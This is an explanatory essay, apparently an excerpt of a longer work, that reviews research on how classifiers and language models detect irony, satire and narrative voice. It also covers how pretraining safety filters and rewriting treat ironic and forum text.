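To build software that detects irony or satire, developers label texts with terms such as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic" and train a model to estimate the probability that the first label fits a new text. The detector flags texts whose probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. It can only reproduce the distinctions recorded in the labels. With a large language model, developers can skip this training and describe the task in a prompt, which researchers call a zero-shot approach, but they still need labelled texts to check the answers.

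Researchers usually report an F1 score instead of the share of right answers, because sarcasm is rare in most collections and a detector that never flagged anything could be right nine times out of ten. Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that carry the label. Recall, R, is the share of labelled texts that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

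### What the labels measure

The easiest labels to collect come from writers who tag their own posts. In 2018 the irony task at SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, started from 3,000 English tweets whose writers had added #irony, #sarcasm or #not. Annotators read them and judged that 604 were not ironic. The organisers, Cynthia Van Hee and colleagues, deleted the hashtags, added enough ordinary tweets to balance the classes, and asked teams to classify each tweet as ironic or not. The best of 43 entries reached an F1 of 0.705.

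People who add #sarcasm to a post want readers to recognize the sarcasm. Swift gave no such signal, and a writer following Anglin's style guide would deliberately avoid giving one. A detector trained on hashtags has therefore learned from people who are unusually willing to signal their irony.

Outside readers can label a text without the writer's help, but their labels record perceived sarcasm, which may differ from what the writer intended. Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy measured the difference in 2020 with a dataset called iSarcasm. They asked people to supply one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and ended up with 4,484 tweets, 777 of them labelled sarcastic by their writers. Outside readers who judged tweets from the same collection had a precision of 0.550, a recall of 0.701 and an F1 of 0.616 against the writers' labels, which means that 45% of the tweets they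 called sarcastic were not meant sarcastically.

The best existing detector scored 0.364 on iSarcasm. A program that called every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.30 on a collection with the same proportion of sarcastic tweets, so the detector had learned little.

SemEval adopted author labels in 2022. The best English entry scored 0.605, close to the score of Oprea and Magdy's readers, though on different texts. Teams did much better when they were given a sarcastic text and its author's literal rewording and had to identify which was which, and the best entry was correct 87% of the time.

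### A ceiling on any score

The left-hander post shows why improving models can't remove some errors. In an equal mix of copies from the joking forum, where 2% are sincere, and the other forum, where 60% are, 31% are sincere overall. A detector given only the words must label every copy the same way, because the copies are identical. It does best by answering "joke", which is right 69% of the time, and a larger model can't improve on that. A detector also given the forum can answer "joke" for the first and "sincere" for the second, which is right 98% and 60% of the time, or 79% overall.

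If outside readers label all the copies as jokes, the words-only detector matches every label and gets a perfect score, even though it is wrong about nearly a third of the authors.

A low score against author labels may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the text doesn't show what the author intended. The best check is to test people on the same text, as Oprea and Magdy did, but many newer benchmarks don't include this test.

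### Sarcasm and satire in recent benchmarks

In August 2024 Yazhou Zhang and colleagues published SarcasmBench, which compared eleven large language models with smaller models trained for the task on six sarcasm datasets. The smaller models did better, and GPT-4 was the best of the large ones. A 2025 benchmark, Sarc7, asked models to sort sarcastic lines, mostly from television comedies, into seven kinds such as deadpan and self-deprecating. Gemini 2.5 had the highest F1 score, 0.366. That score is hard to judge because viewers might well disagree about whether a line is deadpan or polite.

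Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, started with about 13,900 sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news sites. People had labelled each sentence individually. Because Romanians abroad often mix languages, the researchers used software to translate some of the words into English, German, French or Italian.

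With no training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had a macro-F1 of 0.713 on the original sentences and 0.695 on the mixed ones. Gemma 3 27B, an older open-weight model from Google, fell from 0.499 to 0.370. When the researchers replaced words at random, Gemma 3 labelled 98% of the factual sentences as satire. Training on the labelled sentences helped far more than using a stronger model, and the newer Gemma 4 31B reached 0.775 on the mixed sentences after this training.

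Smădu and colleagues also had people check a small set of mixed sentences. GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 0.550 and 0.611 on these without training, and the trained Gemma 4 scored 0.726. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5, but this probably means little because the 391 sentences are variants of at most 50 originals, so a few odd sentences could change the ranking.

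Romanian satire is surprisingly hard for models this capable, most likely because the test items leave out information a reader would use. Each item is a single sentence, and the dataset's builders replaced the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags so that models couldn't learn that a certain politician's name means satire. But someone who doesn't know which politician a sentence is about will struggle to see that it mocks him.

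Leaving such clues in causes the opposite problem. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by McHardy and others, which found that satire detectors relied on superficial marks of the publication. If all the satire in a dataset comes from a few websites, a detector can score well by recognising their house style. Some of the gain from training on the Romanian sentences may also have come from recognising house style.

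### Explaining a joke

A reader of satire also has to find its target, which the students who watched Colbert did with mixed success. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked models what each of 1,000 articles satirised and how. Half came from *The Onion* and half from its Australian counterpart, the *Betoota Advocate*. The models did not have to detect satire, since every article was satirical, and they could search the web for local background.

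One prompt asked only for an explanation. The other used the unreliable narrator, which the critic Wayne Booth defined in 1961 as one who doesn't speak or act by the norms of the work. It asked the model to identify the article's kind of narrator, the narrator's surface message, the author's actual meaning, and how the gap between the two created the satire. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers from 1 to 5.

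The narrator prompt raised the explanation scores of all four small open models. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on *Onion* articles, from 2.19 to 3.09. But a control prompt with the same four steps and no mention of narrators did better than the narrator prompt in seven of eight comparisons. The literary theory seems to have contributed little beyond a sensible order of questions.

Small models were much worse at naming the target. About half of their answers got the lowest grade, often because the model treated the article's invented people and events as real. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on 100 Australian articles, scored 4.48 for the target and 4.98 for the explanation with the plain prompt. The explanation scores are less trustworthy, because three human graders agreed well about targets but poorly about explanations. The grading model also had no reference answers and may have given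 higher scores to long answers that used the expected vocabulary. Even so, the gap between small and large models is too wide for these problems to explain.

Gupta and colleagues had language models classify narrators by type, and the results depended heavily on the model. For the same 500 Australian articles, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 354 narrators as naïfs, who don't see that what they describe is obviously wrong, while Mistral 7B labelled 295 as madmen, who are far too worked up about something trivial. A dataset labelled by either model would mostly reflect that model's biases.

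The types come from an earlier paper, *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025), for which experts in English literature labeled 817 first-person texts, including fiction, blog posts, hotel reviews and posts from a Reddit forum. They looked for verbal signs of doubt ("it's hard to remember"), for contradiction by another character or by the narrator's own past, and for a match with one of four stock types, including the naïf and the madman. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

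The best macro-F1 for any model was 0.64 on verbal signs, 0.36 on contradiction and 0.31 on stock types. The models included Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o3-mini, and current models are much stronger. The order makes sense, because a phrase like "I think" appears in the text, while a narrator's blindness to his own cruelty has to be inferred, as with Swift's projector, who calmly prices carcasses and is a naïf in this scheme. In the satire experiment, the grader accepted 98% of GPT-5.6 Sol's narrator types, but it checked only whether each choice was well justified, which is a much easier test than matching an expert's label.

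Brei and colleagues follow Booth in leaving out narrators who deliberately mislead. This is reasonable for literature, but it also excludes cases such as a man who wants left-handers gone and says he's joking.

### Dark humour

Dark humour, such as jokes about race, disability or death, is closer to the forum posts that worry moderators. For *D-HUMOR*, Kasu, Rehman and colleagues (2025) collected 4,379 memes from Reddit and had three computer science students label each one for dark humour, its target and its intensity. The students agreed fairly well on whether a meme was dark humour (0.70 after correction for chance) and less well on how intense it was (0.59).

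The best system combined the picture, the text in the picture, and an explanation written by a language model. It reached 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for answering "no" every time. A small language model given only the text reached 72%, and the best image-only system reached 65%. The text therefore provided most of the information the detector could use, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has only the extracted text.

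None of these labels concerns stance. A meme that mocks racists and one that mocks their victims can both be dark humour, and both would have "race" as their target. A curator who used such a detector to find jokes could remove both or keep both, but could not separate them.

### Speech and thought in fiction

In fiction, software first has to find which words belong to a character. Brunner, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *To BERT or not to BERT*, trained a separate program to detect each of four ways of presenting speech or thought in German texts: direct, indirect, free indirect and what they call reported discourse, which mentions an act of speech or thought without giving its content, as in "He talked about lunch."

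A later program, the *ModernGBERT Redewiedergabe Tagger*, separates speech from thought. The table gives F1 scores for both, and the agreement between human annotators in the 2020 study.

| Form | Brunner and colleagues, best program | Brunner and colleagues, human agreement | Later tagger, speech | Later tagger, thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Indirect | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
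| Reported | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Free indirect | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

Free indirect discourse had the lowest score in 2020, just below reported speech and thought. It was also the only form besides direct discourse on which the program fell well short of human agreement. The later tagger does reasonably well on free indirect speech, such as the aunt's refusal to be driven by a left-hander. It does much worse on free indirect thought, the form of Emma's joy at the mirror, than on any other kind of thought, though the test contained only 251 tokens of it.

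The 2020 program had a precision of 0.78 on free indirect discourse but a recall of only 0.47, so it missed just over half of the words it should have found. The training data may partly explain this. The historical texts contained too few examples, so the team let an early version of the program search novels for more and had people check what it found. Passages that the early version overlooked went into the training data as ordinary narration, which would have trained the final program to overlook similar ones. The comparison between forms is also rough, because the test for free indirect discourse used 22 excerpts from dime novels that one person had labelled, while the other three tests used older texts with labels that several people had agreed on.

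English studies often leave out free indirect discourse. Di Polo, Ocal and Finlayson (2026), in *Baselines for Detection and Classification of Discourse Presentation in English Narrative*, sorted clauses into direct speech or writing, direct thought, indirect speech or writing, indirect thought, and plain narrative. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when prompted to do the task, had an F1 of 0.71 and failed to identify indirect thought. A version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.88 after training on labelled examples, but only 0.60 on indirect speech and writing. None of these five classes fits "Oh, these wretched left-handers!" well, and a program that labels it as narrative attributes Mrs Pell's prejudice to the narrator.

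### Whose eyes, whose values

Other researchers ask more broadly through whose eyes the narrator shows a scene, which literary scholars call focalization. Focalization is internal when readers learn what one character knows and feels, external when they learn only what an observer could see, and "zero" when the narrator knows everyone's thoughts.

Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Says Who?*, had annotators sort 256 paragraphs from 16 Stephen King novels. Agreement was modest, at 0.55 in the first round and 0.65 in the second, again corrected for chance. One of the main difficulties was free indirect discourse, though it was not called that. The narration of *Wizard and Glass* refers scornfully to "three In-World brats", and annotators had to decide whether this was a villain's view or an outside narrator's remark. They agreed on a rule that such passages were internal.

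GPT-4o had an overall F1 of 0.85 against the labels the annotators agreed on, compared with 0.72 for a simple program that counted words. It scored 0.89 on internal focalization but only 0.36 on zero focalization. Its confidence averaged 0.96 on paragraphs where the annotators had agreed and 0.91 where they hadn't. The difference is small, but someone labelling thousands of novels could use it to choose which paragraphs a person should check.

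Newer models still struggle with Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. *FocalLens* (2026) presents a tool that maps perspective in stories, and tests GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as labellers for it. All three scored 0.80 to 0.82 on Charlotte Perkins Gilman's short story *The Yellow Wallpaper*, which has a single first-person narrator, but 0.57 to 0.69 on *Persuasion*.

One of the labels, "ideological", marked whether an event foregrounds a character's values and beliefs. GPT-5.4's F1 on it fell from 0.84 in the short story *The Yellow Wallpaper* to 0.71 in *Persuasion*, and Gemini's fell from 0.60 to 0.49. The developers attribute the drop to the novel's length and larger cast. Austen's heavy use of free indirect discourse is an equally good explanation, since *The Yellow Wallpaper* has a first-person narrator and hardly needs the technique. The texts differ in length, cast and narration, so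 the experiment can't separate these explanations. Two of the developers settled the answer key through discussion, so there is no measure of how often careful readers would disagree.

### Quotation and counterspeech

Classifiers for abusive language have a related problem with rebuttals, which repeat somebody else's words. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, and found that Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, marked as hateful most sentences that quoted hate speech to denounce it. Three years later, Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer such mistakes, though still in about one case in five. Prompts that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced but did not eliminate the errors, both in telling the two apart and in the moderation decisions that followed.

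A cruder remedy is to treat anything inside quotation marks as a mention. *NightmareDiscourseBench* (Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh, 2026) shows why this fails even in published novels, where editors have tidied the punctuation. BookNLP, a popular program that finds characters' speech by its quotation marks, had an average F1 ranging from 0.74 to 0.88 on four sets of English fiction. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* reports conversation without quotation marks, so the program would miss every line. In Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, no character speaks the quoted phrase "not the thing"; the narrator is ironically echoing what fashionable New York disapproved of.

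GPT-4's error rates from 2024 are almost certainly higher than the best current models' would be, because a better prompt helped so much. They may still be close to the error rates of the small, cheap classifiers that platforms run on every post.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, answers that appear above the ordinary search results. Within days people were sharing screenshots of bad ones. One recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day.

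The glue came from a joke that a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier in the voice of a helpful home cook. The rocks came from a 2021 article in *The Onion* that attributed the advice to geologists at Berkeley. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained later that month that almost nobody had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, and that a geological software company had republished the satire on its own site. The system had found that copy, on a site where readers would not expect a joke.

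The evidence suggests that the glue answer came from a joke that AI Overviews retrieved and treated as serious advice, rather than one its language model had learned as fact in training. The system retrieves web pages for a question, and the model writes an answer based on them. The glue answer had the same measurement as the Reddit comment, the same advice that the glue be non-toxic and the same promise of extra "tackiness", as would be expected if the model had copied from a retrieved page. Google's fixes were also mostly to retrieval, limiting the use of satire, humour and forum posts in the answers.

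A clean test would be to ask the same model the same question without supplying any pages. If it still recommended glue, training would be the likely source. Reid doesn't report such a test, and she had an interest in describing the errors as rare accidents of search. But the model could have given these answers without having learned in training to recommend glue. It only had to treat a joke as a serious claim, and in the case of the rocks it lacked the clue most human readers would have relied on, the name of *The Onion* at the top of the page.

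### What current models handle well and badly

The strongest models understand satire well when they have the whole article, its target is a public matter, and they already know or suspect that it's a joke. The best evidence is GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on the *Betoota Advocate*. Models are also reliable at finding direct speech and following the perspective of a single first-person narrator.

Software and language models are much less reliable with a single sentence that has lost its names and its source. The Romanian benchmark presents satire this way, and many scraped posts reach datasets in the same form. They also struggle with thoughts that a novelist gives without attribution, and the example of *Persuasion* suggests that this extends to deciding whose values a passage expresses. Better models should improve some of this, since human annotators found more free indirect discourse than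 the software did. There may be less room for improvement on short jokes, because human readers don't recover the author's intention very well either.

How well software and language models detect ironic extremism is largely untested. Labels based on hashtags miss it, outside readers can only record how a post looked to them, and the people who wrote the posts have good reason to lie when asked what they meant. A proper benchmark would pair public posts with evidence of what their writers said in private, such as the leaked Discord logs from Charlottesville, but it would cover only people whose messages leaked.

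## What pretraining filters do with ironic, satirical and forum text

Developers who filter pretraining data generally score it for harm, not for irony or satire. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts the filtering methods into eight kinds, including word lists, blocked websites and classifiers that estimate toxicity. None of the eight tests for what an author meant. Many companies publish little about their filters, so most of what outsiders know comes from academic and open projects.

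### A scale from 0 to 5

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe one filter in unusual detail, including its instructions, training data and some of its mistakes. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on web text they had first scored for safety.

Using a large model to process hundreds of billions of tokens is expensive, so OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample and two cheaper models scored the rest. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model given the same written instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other was an embedding classifier, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers and learns from labelled examples which score to give it. Each document's final score was the higher of the two.

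Text with no profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities scores 0. Mild profanity and "mild romantic situations" score 1. Minor insults and "sarcastic remarks without severe offense" score 2, and stereotypes and "prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent" score 3. Slurs, conspiracy theories and extremist beliefs score 4. Hate speech, threats and the promotion of illegal acts score 5. The scorer gives the highest score that applies.

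Maini and colleagues also tell the scorer to understand the text's "content, context, and tone", which might help a capable model recognise a joke. But no criterion covers whether the author endorses the view. The criteria list extremist beliefs at 4 with no exception for quoting or mocking them, and sarcasm scores 2 whatever its target. The criteria for 4 and 5 come closest to covering stance, since they mention "encouraging" and "promotion", but a satirical narrator can promote a view the author rejects, as Swift's does with eating children.

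### Scoring the specimens by hand

The scores in this table are only an illustration, made by applying Maini and colleagues' criteria by hand. Maini and colleagues did not score Swift, Flaubert or the left-hander post themselves.

| Text | Criterion that fits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *A Modest Proposal*, taken literally | Promotion of illegal or harmful actions | 5 |
| *A Modest Proposal*, recognised as satire | Detailed references to illegal activities | 4 |
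| Left-hander post, taken literally | Call to action against a group | 5 |
| Left-hander post, taken as a joke | Sarcastic remark, or perhaps a stereotype | 2 or 3 |
| Emma at the mirror | Mild romantic situation | 1 |
| Mrs Pell's "Oh, these wretched left-handers!" | Prejudiced remark without aggressive intent | 3 |

A scorer that recognises the satire in Swift's "A Modest Proposal" lowers the essay's score by only one point, because the essay still describes killing and selling children in detail. The left-hander post could score anything from 2 to 5 depending on how the scorer interprets its tone, but it would get the same score whether its author was joking, bigoted or repeating someone else's joke, because the words would be the same.

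Flaubert's sentence, which Pinard read out in court as an example of a danger to public morals, scores 1. Mrs Pell's outburst scores 3 whether the novelist despises her or agrees with her.

A language model might rate Swift's essay higher than the criteria suggest, since its training data probably included the essay and many commentaries on it. It would not have this background for a new satire by an unknown writer.

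### What the classifier learned from

Maini and colleagues trained the classifier on 30,000 random examples from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages that had already been through simple toxicity filters. They added 3,000 toxic online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, 3,000 machine-written toxic statements from the ToxiGen dataset, and 3,000 examples from 4chan, 125 for each of 24 categories of unsafe or toxic content.

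The 4chan examples probably matter more than you would expect from their number. In Locus Lab's released *safety_data* files, the 4chan file is 5.3 megabytes, compared with 0.76 for Jigsaw and 0.25 for ToxiGen. That makes 4chan about 84% of the added material by size, but this is a rough estimate because the files are compressed and may contain more than the text.

These examples should help the classifier recognise bigotry in forum slang, which it would seldom meet in ordinary web pages. But the team chose them to represent harmful categories, and the mix has no matching set of harmless 4chan posts about anime or video games. The classifier could therefore have learned to treat the style of the boards, including its in-jokes, as a sign of harm. The published results don't show whether this happened. Scoring harmless threads from the same boards would be a simple test.

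Maini and colleagues also made the classifier more cautious on purpose. Most web pages score 0, so they multiplied the training loss on every example with a higher score by a factor λ, which was 100 for the larger classifiers they tested. In theory, if the true probability that a text is unsafe is p, a classifier trained this way will estimate it as

λp / (λp + 1 − p)

With λ at 100, the classifier is penalized 100 times as much for missing a threat as for wrongly flagging a joke, so it estimates a probability of about 50% for a text that has a 1% chance of being unsafe.

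### Accuracy and over-scoring

The team tested the two scorers on web text that GPT-4o-mini had already scored. Together, the scorers gave 1 or higher to 95% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, but they gave 3 or higher to only 75% of the texts it had scored 3 or higher.

Keeping the higher of the two classifiers' scores gave an F1 of 0.36, averaged over the six possible scores, compared with 0.41 for the embedding classifier alone. This method catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text. Maini and colleagues accepted the extra false alarms because they wanted as little harmful text as possible in the data they treated as safe.

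The embedding classifier alone missed 32% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini scored at 3 or more, and Qwen missed 48%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 15% of these texts, but both missed 25%, so they tended to miss the same ones. This would be expected if some harmful texts contain few harmful words, though the figures don't show what the missed texts were. Because GPT-4o-mini supplied the reference scores, a scorer that repeated its misreadings of irony would be counted as correct on those texts.

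Other small models that the team tried scored harmless text far too high. Meta's LLaMA models often gave 4 or 5 to texts that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. One was an article about a student who built robotic sunglasses that lower a shade in bright light. It opens with a mock apocalypse in which strange weather precedes the earth's end "in a merciful ball of fire" and the sun is "a massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". LLaMA 3.1-8B gave the article a 4, with the explanation "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

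Maini and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5-7B as their scorer instead, so this mistake did not affect their data. Failure to understand jokes was also only part of the problem, since a smaller Qwen model gave a 3 for "illegal activity" to a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets with no irony in it. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes. The sunglasses article is still informative because LLaMA gave the same reason that a reader who took the opening literally would give.

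### Two kinds of error

A filter can remove text that criticises or ridicules a harmful view, which leaves the model with fewer examples of people rebutting it. It can also keep text that presents a sincerely held harmful view as a joke, so the model still trains on material the filter was meant to remove.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages by intent to avoid removing criticism. Its categories were safe, "topical" and toxic, where topical pages discuss a harm, as news reports and academic studies do, and toxic pages promote it. The paper used labels from a prompted GPT-4o to train a cheaper classifier, HarmFormer. HarmFormer's F1 score for the toxic label was 0.91 on sexual content but 0.51 on hate and violence. Most of the pages it wrongly labelled toxic only reported hateful statements or violent incidents.

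A filter can confuse reporting with promotion even when its instructions explain the difference. Satire is probably harder to classify, since a news report usually names the person whose words it repeats, while Swift never steps out of his narrator's voice. *Towards Safer Pretraining* has no separate category for text that appears to promote a harm in order to attack it.

There is less evidence about disguised harm. *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* (2025) found that sarcasm and implicit hate speech share much of their vocabulary, and that training a classifier on sarcasm first made it better at detecting hate. The classifier still detected implicit hate less well than explicit hate. Word filters can't sensibly block "jogger", which some 8kun users write in place of a slur.

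Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it can't separate identical texts, which all get the same score. Given 200 copies of the left-hander post, half from the joking forum and half from the other, a filter that uses only the words must treat them all the same way. It either keeps all 62 sincere demands or removes all 138 jokes.

*FakeSpotter* (2026), a tool for detecting misinformation, computes a "LOL score" for irony and sarcasm and marks texts with high scores as uncertain. This doesn't separate satire from misinformation, as its developers acknowledge, but a curator could use the mark to send doubtful texts to a person or a stronger model.

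### What two readers would have kept

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared automated decisions with human ones, testing four pretraining filters on web sentences that mentioned a gender or a regional origin. Two of the filters are word lists, HateBase (slurs) and the Shutterstock list (mostly sexual words). The other two are classifiers, one from Dolma (an open dataset for training language models) and HateBERT (a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities). The team also tested Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, three guardrail models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers after release.

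Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they said whether they would remove it and what harm could come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged.

These percentages probably overstate how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also saw single sentences, and although they agreed on 85% of them, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.46.

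Their most common worry about removing a sentence was the loss of practical information (76 cases), such as how doctors examine warts. They also worried about losing a political viewpoint (54), the representation of a group (37) or first-person testimony (16). When they wanted a sentence removed, the most common reasons were that it treated sex workers as goods (41 cases), invited people to do something risky, such as buying cannabis sweets (35), or objectified people by race (32). They cited hate speech or discrimination in only 14 cases.

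One sentence that automated systems flagged but the students would have kept depends on irony, though irony is not among the main reasons on either side. It says that in the early 1970s a Black woman singing about sexual gratification "went over like a pimp at a day care center". The crude comparison describes how audiences reacted, and the writer may well think they were wrong.

The systems also disagreed with one another. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock word list was the only filter that agreed notably with the guardrails, at 0.25 to 0.50. Whether a crude joke stays in the training data may therefore depend largely on which filter a developer chose.

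### Word lists

A word-list filter removes any sentence or page that contains a listed word, whether the text uses the word or only mentions it. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over samples of Common Crawl, the most frequent matches included "sex", "ass" and "nude" for the Shutterstock list, and "slave", "blacks" and "married to" for HateBase. A history of abolition would therefore match HateBase, and a wedding notice might too.

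People who write about prejudice against themselves usually have to name their own group, so lists that flag those names will remove some of the best criticism. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found that, among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the Shutterstock list matched 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The left-hander post would almost certainly pass both lists, as would a version about a persecuted minority if it contained no slurs.

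Classifiers look at more than single words, but they differ in what they catch. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged as harmful. A quality filter that removed sentences unlike Wikipedia took out 15% of the text but left about 90% of the sentences that harm filters had flagged. Such a filter would probably remove slangy jokes more often than polished propaganda.

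### Removing whole forums

Developers can also block a whole source without judging each text. For its Reddit section, *Dolma* (2024) excluded 26,123 subreddits, or topic forums, that were banned or sexually explicit. Blocking by source takes into account where a text was posted, which a filter reading only the words can't do. In the left-hander example, dropping the forum where 60% of the posts are sincere would remove 60 of the 62 sincere demands and only 40 of the 138 jokes.

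Filtering by forum works only if the developer knows what each forum is like. A list of banned forums reflects the decisions of Reddit's administrators, who may have banned one forum for harassment and overlooked another just as hateful. Blocking all of 4chan would also remove its harmless boards, and blocking every forum that repeats bigotry would remove those that repeat it to mock it.

Dolma's other rules affect jokes for reasons unrelated to harm. Its developers dropped comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400, so the left-hander gag would be too short to keep. They dropped comments with fewer than three net votes, which favours jokes that a forum's members liked, whatever their views. They also deleted exact duplicates, partly to reduce "copypasta", blocks of text that people paste repeatedly for comic effect. A gag whose day number changes with each post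 would escape this rule.

They treated each post and comment as a separate document, because small test models trained that way did better on benchmarks than models trained on whole threads. This removes useful context for irony, since a long mock rant that passes the other filters reaches the model without the replies that show how the forum's regular users took it.

### Filtering single tokens

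Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer method, which removes particular tokens from a document and keeps the rest. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a classifier to mark medical tokens. In one version, they replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder. In the other, called loss masking, the model could still read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. Each token gets a weight m_t, which is 0 if the classifier marked it and 1 otherwise, and the training loss becomes

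L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ m_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where M is the number of unmarked tokens.

In Rathi and Radford's largest model, replacing the tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute about 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to "fuzzy" traits such as a model's character, but they did not test this.

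It may not work as well for attitudes. The same paper notes that a model will have seen the words in a toxic text many times in harmless settings, so masking them in one place doesn't make them unfamiliar. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering removed knowledge related to biological threats and that the removal was hard to undo. It speculates that toxicity is different because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic.

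Loss masking could still suit counterspeech. A developer could mask the few words that a rebuttal repeats from a hateful post, so that the model learns from the reply but still sees the original claim as context. The same could be done for Mrs Pell's exclamation, if the classifier could tell that it is hers. Masking would not help much with *A Modest Proposal*, because the narrator argues for his scheme throughout the essay, and masking those arguments would leave the model little satire to learn from.

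## What happens to such text when it is rewritten or annotated

Developers who don't want to delete or mask a harmful document can have a language model rewrite it, or keep it and add a tag or comment. Rewriting destroys most irony, while tags and comments preserve it but may describe it wrongly.

### Harmful pages as school lessons

Harmful pages often contain facts worth knowing, so Maini and colleagues did not want to discard everything their scorer flagged. They had Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B recontextualize such pages as explanations of the harm. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

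For each page, software picked one of a dozen prompts at random. The seven published prompts ask for a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a conversation between a parent and a child, a conversation between two friends, or a YouTube Kids video. The intended audience is always middle school pupils, roughly 11 to 14 years old.

The team prompts the model to keep the central ideas and to explain, before or after each sensitive one, why it is sensitive. Every sentence must also be safe when read alone, a rule the team found by trial and error. Early on, the team asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, and the model left out too much. The team then asked for a disclaimer at the start, which made the text wordy and still lost key points. The model kept more of the facts once the team told it that it was teaching students with "malleable minds" and that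 no sentence should be harmful out of context.

One published example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes the bodies of the three Black victims and adds that such postcards "were popular souvenirs in the U.S." In the rewrite, a child asks about an old picture, and a parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history and often had to do with racism. The rewrite condemns the killings, while the original caption takes no stance. But the published excerpt of the rewrite omits Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade. The souvenir trade is the most damning fact on the page because it shows that people bought these pictures for pleasure. The rewrite also describes the victims as "hanging from trees", which the original does not mention.

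### Why irony breaks the sentence rule

Swift's kind of irony depends on sentences that state a harmful view without rejecting it. Readers can tell that he rejects it from other sentences or from what they know about him. The rule requires any sentence that states a harmful view to also show that the view is wrong, which removes the irony. The only other way to follow the rule is to leave the view out, so even a very capable rewriter can't follow it and keep this kind of irony.

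Irony that sounds harmless passes the rule easily. For example, Grice's "X is a fine friend", said of a man who has betrayed a secret, is harmless even out of context. The rule mainly affects writers who speak in the voice of the people they attack.

Swift's line about landlords shows what goes missing. His narrator admits that infant meat will be expensive and "therefore very proper for landlords", who "have already devoured most of the parents" and so "seem to have the best title to the children". Here is an invented rewrite, in the form of a teacher's script, by someone who understands the essay:

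> Jonathan Swift once pretended to suggest something terrible because he wanted people to notice how cruelly they treated the poor. He wrote that landlords should eat poor children, which would be a horrible crime, and he did not want anyone to do it. He also wrote that landlords had "devoured" the parents, by which he meant that they took so much rent that families went hungry.

Every sentence in the script is true, and a pupil could learn a good deal from it, but it loses the voice of Swift's narrator and only reports that somebody was cruel. The narrator is courteous and uses the language of property, as if a landlord might have a claim to a child as he would to a field. His politeness shows how a respectable man could come to think this way.

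The script also removes the need for inference. A reader of the original has to notice that "devoured" is figurative for the parents and literal for the children, and then conclude that the landlords' present conduct is not so different from the narrator's plan. The script states that conclusion, which leaves a model in training less to infer. To predict "devoured most of the parents" well in the original, a model has to infer that the narrator's proposal is an attack on landlords, whereas the script explains this before "devoured" appears.

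The target survived only because the rewriter knew what it was. Someone who took the line at face value might write this instead:

> Long ago, a man said that landlords should be allowed to eat children. This was very wrong, because every child deserves to be safe.

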